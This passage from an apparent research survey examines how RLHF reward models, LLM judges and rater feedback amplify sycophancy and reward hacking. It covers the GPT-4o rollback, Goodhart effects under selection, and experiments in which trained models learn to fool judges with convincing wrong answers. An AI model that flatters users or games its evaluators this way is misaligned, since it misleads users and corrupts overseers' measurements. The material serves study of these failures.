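| Allen AI, Llama | 58% | 99.6% |

An evaluator whose judgments weren't swayed by the user's suggestion would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. Allen AI's model is almost always correct when the user is right, but it errs more than half the time when the user is wrong. A producer trained against this model could often get a higher reward by endorsing a user's mistake, even one the model would mark as wrong if the user hadn't suggested it. The three Skywork models were trained with the same method, yet their scores differ widely, so the size or type of the starting model probably matters too.

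Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases from the reward models. They took the average difference in activations between two kinds of text, such as hedged and direct answers, and subtracted that direction from the model's activations. This reduced biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer. It did not work for sycophancy, because weakening agreement with wrong suggestions also weakened agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

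That failure fits the worry that a reward model trained mostly on users who are right will learn to reward agreement itself. It doesn't prove this, since a more complicated intervention might still separate the two. Preference pairs that hold warmth fixed might help teach the difference. *FIGS* contains 50 such pairs, in which both replies have the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, and only the conclusion differs.

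Neither study traces a bias all the way from raters to a reward model. The first found no excess preference for flattery in the reward models, and the second included no human judgments of the same answers. Some of the agreement that Fein and colleagues measured may therefore come from the starting models or from how reward models generalise, rather than from raters' taste.

### When training increases agreement

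Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a given reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the probability of agreement is then

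$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_0(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{0}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers the starting model would give. Since $Z(x)$ is positive, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when agreement and the exponential of the reward tend to go together. If training pushes only gently, this reduces to a comparison of averages: agreement rises when agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections.

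How much the rate of agreement rises depends on the starting model. Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. Training will then raise a 20 percent rate of agreement to 40 percent, but a 1 percent rate to only 2.7 percent. A model that reliably corrects a falsehood gives few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

With harder training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose, using the scores from the earlier example, that half of a model's answers are blunt corrections, which score 1.5. Of the agreeing answers, nine in ten are mildly warm and score 0.5, and one in ten is gushing and scores 2.5. Corrections have the higher average, so with $\beta = 1$ the rate of agreement falls from 50 to 38 percent. With $\beta = 3$ it rises to 67 percent, almost all of it gushing. A developer who tested only $\beta = 1$ would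 conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to raters. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they convert the probability $P$ that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences, agreeing answers receive a higher mean reward than corrections exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

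The reward can therefore favour correction even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few falsehoods that raters firmly reject can outweigh many small wins for flattery. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 55 percent of the time in nine pairs and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28, and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

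They next drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-*N*). As they drew more answers, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The researchers had measured the reward gap on another model's answers, so it predicted results for answers it had not been measured on. These results also mean that the same reward model can make a producer more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, with the overall effect depending on the mix of prompts.

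The exact formulas assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. The best-of-*N* test suggests that the direction of the effect is the same without them.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a user who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way, but its data differs from the other datasets in too many ways for a comparison to test the conjecture.

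They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty for answers that endorse a false belief. To apply it, a developer needs a way to detect false beliefs. If the detector makes the same mistake as the user, the reward for agreement stays in place.

### Rubrics that reward validation

Replacing raters with an LLM judge removes the raters' preference for agreement but can introduce another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and ideals similar to fairness, from a catalogue of real conversations with an AI. They selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

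Several rubrics nevertheless defined their value as a form of agreement, though the value's name alone would have given people little reason to object. The supportiveness rubric gave credit for validating users' views and deducted it for challenging them. The social harmony rubric told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers also wrote a rubric for the opposite of each value and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, under each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, they gave each copy 3,328 test messages and counted how often it agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the user's claim.

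The copies trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained under the opposite rubrics and 37.9 percent under a neutral one. For all 20 values, the rate was higher than under the opposite rubric, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

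This clearly shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often that happens. The study used one 3B model, one training algorithm, and values chosen to make the effect easy to see. For 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. Most of the inappropriate agreement also appeared under the neutral rubric, so changing the rubric would have removed only a small part of it.

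A more artificial experiment shows how a model learns a judge's preferences during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a fixed bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as a blessing, self-praise or certain words. They also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, a small Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus while the original score stalled or fell.

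The model learned to exploit a feature sooner when that feature often appeared in good answers early in training. On a set of instruction-following tasks, favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting it around step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but if it holds, models would pick up warmth easily, since many good answers are also friendly.

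Blessings are the closest of these features to warmth. The model never learned to exploit the bonus for blessings on the instruction-following tasks, but it did on health questions, and most of the benefit of training disappeared. Its score on a health benchmark rose from 42.8 to only 43.2, compared with 47.4 when it trained without a bonus.

### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

A taste for warmth would do little harm if developers could add warmth without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this is possible on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 conversations that users had shared online, instructing it to make the replies warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned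 each model on the rewritten replies. The experiment didn't use a reward model, so it tests what added warmth does to a model, whatever the reason for adding it.

On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' across four tests, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

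Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. A developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors. The warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. Instructing models to be warm without retraining them had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

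The most informative control fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations was not itself the cause, though the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the original study never trained models on the replies in their original tone. They ran that comparison on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using a larger set of similar conversations. Training on the unaltered replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. For example, the Llama model's score on a test of common falsehoods fell by 9 points in both cases. They conclude that much of the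 loss comes from training on casual conversations that look nothing like the tests.

This objection is strong for small models but less convincing for the larger ones, which were harmed little by training on cold rewrites of the same conversations. But cold training might itself improve accuracy, hiding some damage from fine-tuning. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would show whether it does.

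Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth is partly to blame. They trained the three models on answers to questions more like those in the tests. One set of answers was warm throughout, and the other varied in tone to suit the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm where the user was wrong. Training on the warm answers lowered scores only slightly in mathematics and factual recall. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three warm models scored 9 to 23 points below the originals, and also below the models trained on varied tones. The firm examples may have taught the models to correct people, and not just to sound firm, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

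In a preliminary experiment, they also trained a 7-billion-weight model using reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to how a taste for warmth would enter a model in practice. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty about beliefs fell, but this was a single run of one model.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

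The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

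Before the release, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

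The two good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. None of the offline evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them all. The A/B test measured users' ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Although it was a separate test on new conversations, these measures reflected much the same immediate approval as the new reward signal. If users liked being flattered, training would increase the flattery, and the A/B test would show this as an improvement.

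The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour as well as their own experience, so they were more likely to notice behaviour that pleased users but was wrong. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would add sycophancy tests and let such concerns block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

The company responsible published this account a week after the release and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed. The account supports the view that users' approval helped make the model sycophantic, but it cannot show that the thumbs-up signal alone would have done so.

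## What does training do with errors that evaluators share?

Training rewards a model for answers that its evaluator overrates, as well as for answers that are good. The evaluator's errors can average zero over all of the model's answers and still be large in the highest-scoring ones, which training makes more common. A second evaluator with the same errors will also overrate the trained model, so its scores will show an improvement that is only partly real.

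### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose the three parts of a score in the additive model are independent and normally distributed across answers, each with a mean of zero. Their variances are 1 for true quality, 0.5 for shared error and 0.5 for judge-specific error, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The judge's expected error on a randomly chosen answer is zero.

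Now suppose the producer writes 16 answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Each part of the score contributes in proportion to its variance, so true quality contributes half, or about 1.25, and the two errors contribute about 0.62 each.

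The developer may suspect that the winner was partly lucky and ask a second judge to rescore it, which removes the first judge's own error. But if the second judge has the same shared error, its score averages the real gain of 1.25 plus 0.62 from that error. The total is about 1.87, or about 50% more than the real gain. An evaluator without the shared error would give 1.25 on average.

Choosing by the average score of several judges changes the result as follows.

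| Judges averaged | True quality of the winner | Shared error | Average judge-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0 |

With more judges, the selected answers are better and the judges' total overstatement falls from 1.25 to 0.72. But the shared error in the winning answer rises slightly, because the scores contain less random noise and selection responds more strongly to what remains, including the shared error. Four judges with errors of the same total size but no shared part would have picked answers with an average quality of 1.58.

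The mix of true quality and shared error also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If a question is so hard for the producer that its answers are all about equally bad, with a variance in quality of 0.1 instead of 1, picking the answer that one judge scores highest out of 16 raises true quality by only 0.17 and shared error by 0.84. Training on such questions mostly teaches the producer the judge's mistakes.

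Reinforcement learning behaves similarly. Let $\beta$ again measure how strongly training optimises. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analysed, true quality in this example rises by $\beta$ and shared error by $\beta/2$, for any number of judges.

The example is optimistic in that true quality always rises. Selection improves the producer, though by less than the scores suggest. Quality can stall or fall only if the errors are occasionally enormous or tend to raise the scores of lower-quality outputs.

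### A limit on the overstatement

Afrin and Shihab proved a limit on how far selection can inflate a score. Suppose a panel picks the best of $K$ answers, and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The expected gap between the winner's score and its true quality is then at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $\bar b$ is any constant error that the panel makes on every answer to that prompt. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error, which is $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$ for $J$ judges.

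The second term grows with the square root of a logarithm, so going from 16 answers to 256 raises it by only 41 percent. Adding judges shrinks only the judge-specific part of $v$, which is also why the effective number of judges is capped. In the example, the limit for 16 answers is 2.35 with one judge and 1.86 with four, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1.67.

The limit is the maximum possible overstatement, and the actual overstatement can be much lower. In the example, one judge's actual overstatement is 1.25, about half the limit. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, number of answers and error correlation, including this example's mix of errors, and the overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the limit.

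The formula provides less assurance about training than about a single round of selection. When a developer picks the best of 16 answers from a fixed model, the errors come from a distribution that the developer can sample in advance. In reinforcement learning, the producer shifts towards the kinds of answers that scored well before, and it may start writing kinds that were not in the sample used to estimate $v$. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved at every step. They warn that this condition can fail when the producer keeps changing during training.

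### When independent errors are not enough

Judges that share no errors can still mislead training if their mistakes are sometimes enormous. In *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) analysed a score that is the sum of true quality and an error unrelated to quality. They found that what happens to the true quality of the selected answers as the score needed for selection rises depends on the *tails* of the distributions of quality and error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

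In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. Among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least five above it. An answer with a very high score is therefore more likely to combine a fairly large error with fairly high quality than to get its score from only one of them. If errors have light tails like these and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected answers rises without limit as selection for high scores gets stronger.

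When errors have heavy tails, a single huge error is the most likely way for an answer to reach a very high score. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true quality, answers selected for high scores end up no better on average than answers picked at random. Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

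Suppose a judge is accurate except that it mistakenly gives one answer in 10,000 a million points, whatever its quality. This error will rarely affect someone who picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, but someone who picks from 100,000 will almost always get a misscored answer of ordinary quality. Averaging the judge's scores with those of nine flawless judges doesn't help, because the misscored answer still averages about 100,000 points. Limiting each judge's scores to between 0 and 10 before averaging would help, since the other nine judges could then outweigh the mistake.

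*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Many developers rely on this penalty to limit the harm from a faulty reward. If the errors have heavy tails, however, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward by occasionally producing a hugely overrated answer, while staying very close to the starting model and becoming no better.

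They also checked whether real reward models have such errors. One open reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the problem. Enormous errors are therefore probably not the main danger with reward models like this one, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

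If errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality, this result implies that harder training should keep improving the model. But Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues in which training too hard against small reward models lowered true quality. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, so the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be worse.

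They give an example of how much a relationship between the judge's errors and true quality can matter. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow the same distribution for good and bad answers, stricter selection raises average quality without limit. Suppose instead that the judge is perfectly accurate on all answers more than one standard deviation from average, and errs as before on the mediocre ones. The judge is now more accurate overall, but very high scores go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers. The average quality of the selected answers never exceeds one standard deviation above the mean, however strict the selection.

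Other theoretical work also finds that tails matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether pushing too hard on the measure is merely useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal, and found that this does not change the kind of outcome when both have light tails. That result can't hold for every relationship between error and quality, at least if success means a high average quality among the selected answers, because the judge who errs only on mediocre answers is a counterexample with light tails.

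### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often try to protect training by averaging the scores of several reward models, which together are called an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the members need to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined each model's initial weights and sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every language model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

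All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed on which answers scored highest. When two models with different pretraining seeds scored 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they gave different summaries the top score more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate each other's top-scoring answers, as the second judge with the shared error does in the example.

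The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models with single reward models by having each pick the best of up to 64 summaries. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the starting model. The figures are for the largest reward model size used in the ensembles.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five reward models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |
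| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |

Differences in pretraining helped more than differences in fine-tuning, which fits the later finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit leanings from the models they start from. The ensemble members still shared the same architecture, web corpus and preference data, so ensembles of less closely related models might do better.

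The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues worried that it shared the ensemble's errors. They repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on this data. PaLM 2 also judged the ensembles better than single reward models, but it detected cases the larger reward model had missed, in which harder training made the answers worse.

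Some errors survived in both kinds of ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing a list rose to about half, although lists appeared in only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. When they trained a model to summarize, its summaries doubled in length. The human raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about answers similar to their training data, but may all make the same error on answers far outside it.

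*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as a developer adds reward models from the same training process, the model trained on their average score approaches the one that the process's average reward model would produce. It does so at a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ reward models. The result is the ideal model if the individual errors average out to zero, but a model trained on the bias if the reward models share one. The paper also shows that the harm from a given error grows exponentially as developers loosen the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

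Ensembles still reduce score inflation. Afrin and Shihab tested every possible panel drawn from five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. The panels chose among up to 32 answers from a very small language model. Compared with single judges, the panel of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overstated the quality of its choices less. No other way of combining the scores led to detectably better answers than a plain average.

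The panel still performed poorly overall. At least one of the 32 answers was right on about 37 percent of the test problems, but the panel picked a right one on only 10 percent. The small model solved just 3 percent of problems on a typical attempt, so the panel had few correct answers to find. As in the example with little variation in quality, the judges' errors strongly affected which answer won.

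### Training against LLM judges

Maths problems are useful for testing LLM judges because researchers can hide the true answers from the judge and use them to measure real progress. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, one judge at a time. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

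The table gives results for the smaller model on 200 problems that were not part of its training, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
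| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In one typical mistake, the best judge accepted a solution that set out every step correctly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Across the 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the Qwen 7B judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76 and 99 percent.

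Wang also repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so something other than the judges may have kept it from improving. That would not explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weaker judges.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern on the full GSM8K test set. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent in a set-up that discouraged step-by-step reasoning. The original judge, held fixed, accepted 65 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and 89 percent after it, which suggests that the wrong answers had become more convincing to it. Judges from different families and of different sizes shared this blind spot.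 Training that instead rewarded exact matches with the true answers raised accuracy by 3 points and did not inflate the judge's scores.

Training against a model's judgement can work very well at first. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) started from a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that had only been pretrained. The model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems and then graded them itself, and the probability it gave to "Yes" determined the reward. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching a second model trained on the true answers. The errors shared by producer and evaluator did little harm in this experiment, even though both were the same model.

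The different starting points may explain why Wang's models improved so much less. Wang had already used 2,000 worked examples to teach them to write solutions, and even training on true answers then added little. A model that has only been pretrained may be able to solve many problems but not reliably write out a solution and a final answer. A judge can teach it to do so even if the judge can't correct the mistakes that remain.

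When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers, because the reward alone doesn't reveal that accuracy is falling.

They then replaced the single evaluator with a panel of four from different families: the Qwen model itself, a Llama model, a Mistral model and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes". It rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed after the initial improvement. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the panel accepted.

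One of this panel's four members was the model in training, so the panel was less independent than four outside judges would have been. The other three came from different developers and did not change during training, but their scores did not prevent the collapse. The panel averaged its members' scores, and the experiment did not test whether a stricter rule, such as requiring every evaluator to accept an answer, would have delayed the collapse.

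High scores can also carry over to judges not used in training, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

### A few true answers

A small number of correct answers prevented the collapse in accuracy that the panel could not prevent. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long training run but included the correct answer in some of the evaluation prompts, so that the evaluator could compare it with the model's solution. Accuracy stayed stable when 10 percent of the prompts included the correct answer and declined only slightly when 1 percent did.

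Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few known answers anchor the evaluator's judgment of correctness. Their reward formula may also have helped. The reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which can't exceed zero but can fall far below it. If persuasive wording raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer from 90 to 99 percent, the reward rises by about 0.095. If the evaluator has the true answer, it may give "Yes" a probability of only 1 in 10,000, making the reward about −9.2. If that happens on one prompt in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by about 0.092 per prompt, which nearly cancels the gain from the wording.

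If the reward were the probability itself, the same wording would raise it by about 0.09 and the check would lower it by only about 0.01. One percent might then be too few. The study did not test this, so it doesn't show that the same fraction would be enough with a different reward formula.

The true answers also seem to have been tested only with the model as its own evaluator, not with the panel of four. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because an evaluator that shares all of the producer's weights should need the most correction. But the evaluator only had to compare two numbers to use a true answer in this experiment. For a question such as how to respond to a grieving user, a developer would first have to establish what a good answer is, and the evaluator could still misjudge whether the producer's reply matched it.

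## Can shared errors be seen in the evaluators' own scores?

Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and all three judges overrated it by 3 points. Both explanations fit the scores, and they would still fit if a thousand more judges also gave it 8.

Afrin and Shihab prove this for any set of scores. In the additive model, pick any amount $h(a)$ for each answer and move it from true quality $q(a)$ to shared error $c(a)$:

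$$s_j(a) = \big(q(a)-h(a)\big) + \big(c(a)+h(a)\big) + u_j(a).$$

The two amounts cancel, so every score stays the same. The gap between two judges' scores, $u_j(a)-u_k(a)$, contains neither quality nor shared error, so it also stays the same. No statistic computed only from the scores can distinguish the two cases.

Requiring the shared error to average zero over the answers to a prompt doesn't help, because $h(a)$ can still be positive for some answers and negative for others. It can even reverse the ranking of two answers. In the vitamin C example, the two judges' scores would fit equally well if the answer with the invented review were the accurate one. To find out which answer is accurate, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the judges' errors behave.

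### What disagreement measures

Disagreement between judges measures only the errors that they do not share. Let $D$ be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean score. If the judges use the same scale and their own errors are unrelated, a panel of $J$ judges has

$$E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ is absent here, although it adds its full variance to the error variance of the panel's mean score, $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$. Suppose panel A has five judges with a shared variance of 4 and a judge-specific variance of 0.5. Its expected disagreement is 0.4, and its mean score has an error variance of 4.1. Panel B also has five judges, with a shared variance of 0.1 and a judge-specific variance of 5. Its expected disagreement is 4, and its mean score has an error variance of 1.1. A developer who trusted the panel with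 less disagreement would choose panel A, although its error variance is almost four times as high.

Disagreement is useful for finding ambiguous prompts or a judge that uses the scale differently, but it is a mistake to discard the cases where judges disagree and trust the rest. On the items that all nine judges got wrong in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, about half of their verdicts were "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5 percent of all items. The researchers could see that the judges favored this label because they had human labels to compare against. From the verdicts alone, it would have been possible that these items contained more contradictions.

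Developers also use disagreement to decide which prompts to collect more preference data on. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which this worked no better than choosing at random. In their own small test, they trained models on prompts with high disagreement and on random prompts, three times each. The high-disagreement models scored 0.023 higher on average with an outside judge, but the 95 percent interval, from −0.023 to 0.069, was too wide to show whether choosing by disagreement helped.

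### Checking judges against a reference

An *external anchor* is evidence of true quality from a source that does not share the evaluators' errors, such as an exact answer to a maths problem. Often the best available reference is another judge, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose an answer's true quality is 8, and three perfect judges score it 8 but the reference judge scores it 6. All three seem to overrate the answer by 2 points, so the reference judge's mistake looks like an error that the panel shares.

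If the reference has an error $\eta$ that is unrelated to the judges' errors, every judge's measured error contains the same extra term, $-\eta$. This term raises the panel's apparent error variance by the variance of $\eta$ but doesn't change how much the judges disagree. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab measured an apparent error variance of 1.626 with a reference whose error variance was 1.

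A second reference can remove this artefact. For each answer, multiply the panel's measured error against one reference by its measured error against the other, then average over many answers. With $\bar e$ for the panel's error and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for the references' errors, all averaging zero,

$$E\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

because the cross terms vanish when the three errors are unrelated. In the simulation this gave 0.623, very close to the true value.

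The condition that the errors are unrelated is hard to meet. If both references overrate an invented citation exactly as much as the panel does, the measured errors are zero and the panel looks perfect. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a learned judge.

Their audit suggests that using reward models from two families is not enough. They used two reward models, one built on Llama 3 and one on Mistral, to score the same answers from a small Qwen model. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems (GSM8K) and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the maths problems that Qwen had solved at least once, the Llama model ranked a correct answer first 73 percent of the time and the Mistral model 66 percent. The open-ended prompts had no true answers, so the audit cannot show which model was worse there.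 But if both had measured the same quality with unrelated errors, their scores should not have been negatively correlated, except by chance, so this pair could not have served as the two references on those prompts.

Even with an exact answer as one reference, the audit had too little data for a useful guarantee. Afrin and Shihab derived a version of their limit on overstatement that uses error variance estimated from two references. With 80 pairs of answers to maths problems, the estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of answers, the limit was at least as large as the largest error possible on the scale. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

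### When people are the reference

Researchers most often check LLM judges against human preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed LLM judges as a cheaper substitute for people's ratings. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time on general chat. Researchers now often treat such agreement as proof that a judge works. For example, *AccessEval* (2025), a test of bias against disabled people, reports correlations above 0.75 between its judges and human raters, which it describes as "confirming their reliability".

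This reasoning is circular if people and judges share a bias. Suppose human ratings, averaged over enough raters that their individual errors disappear, equal an answer's true quality plus half its warmth. A judge's score equals true quality plus some multiple of warmth plus the judge's own error. If quality, warmth and the judge's error are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the correlations are as follows.

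| Judge's weight on warmth | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.5, the same as the raters' | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

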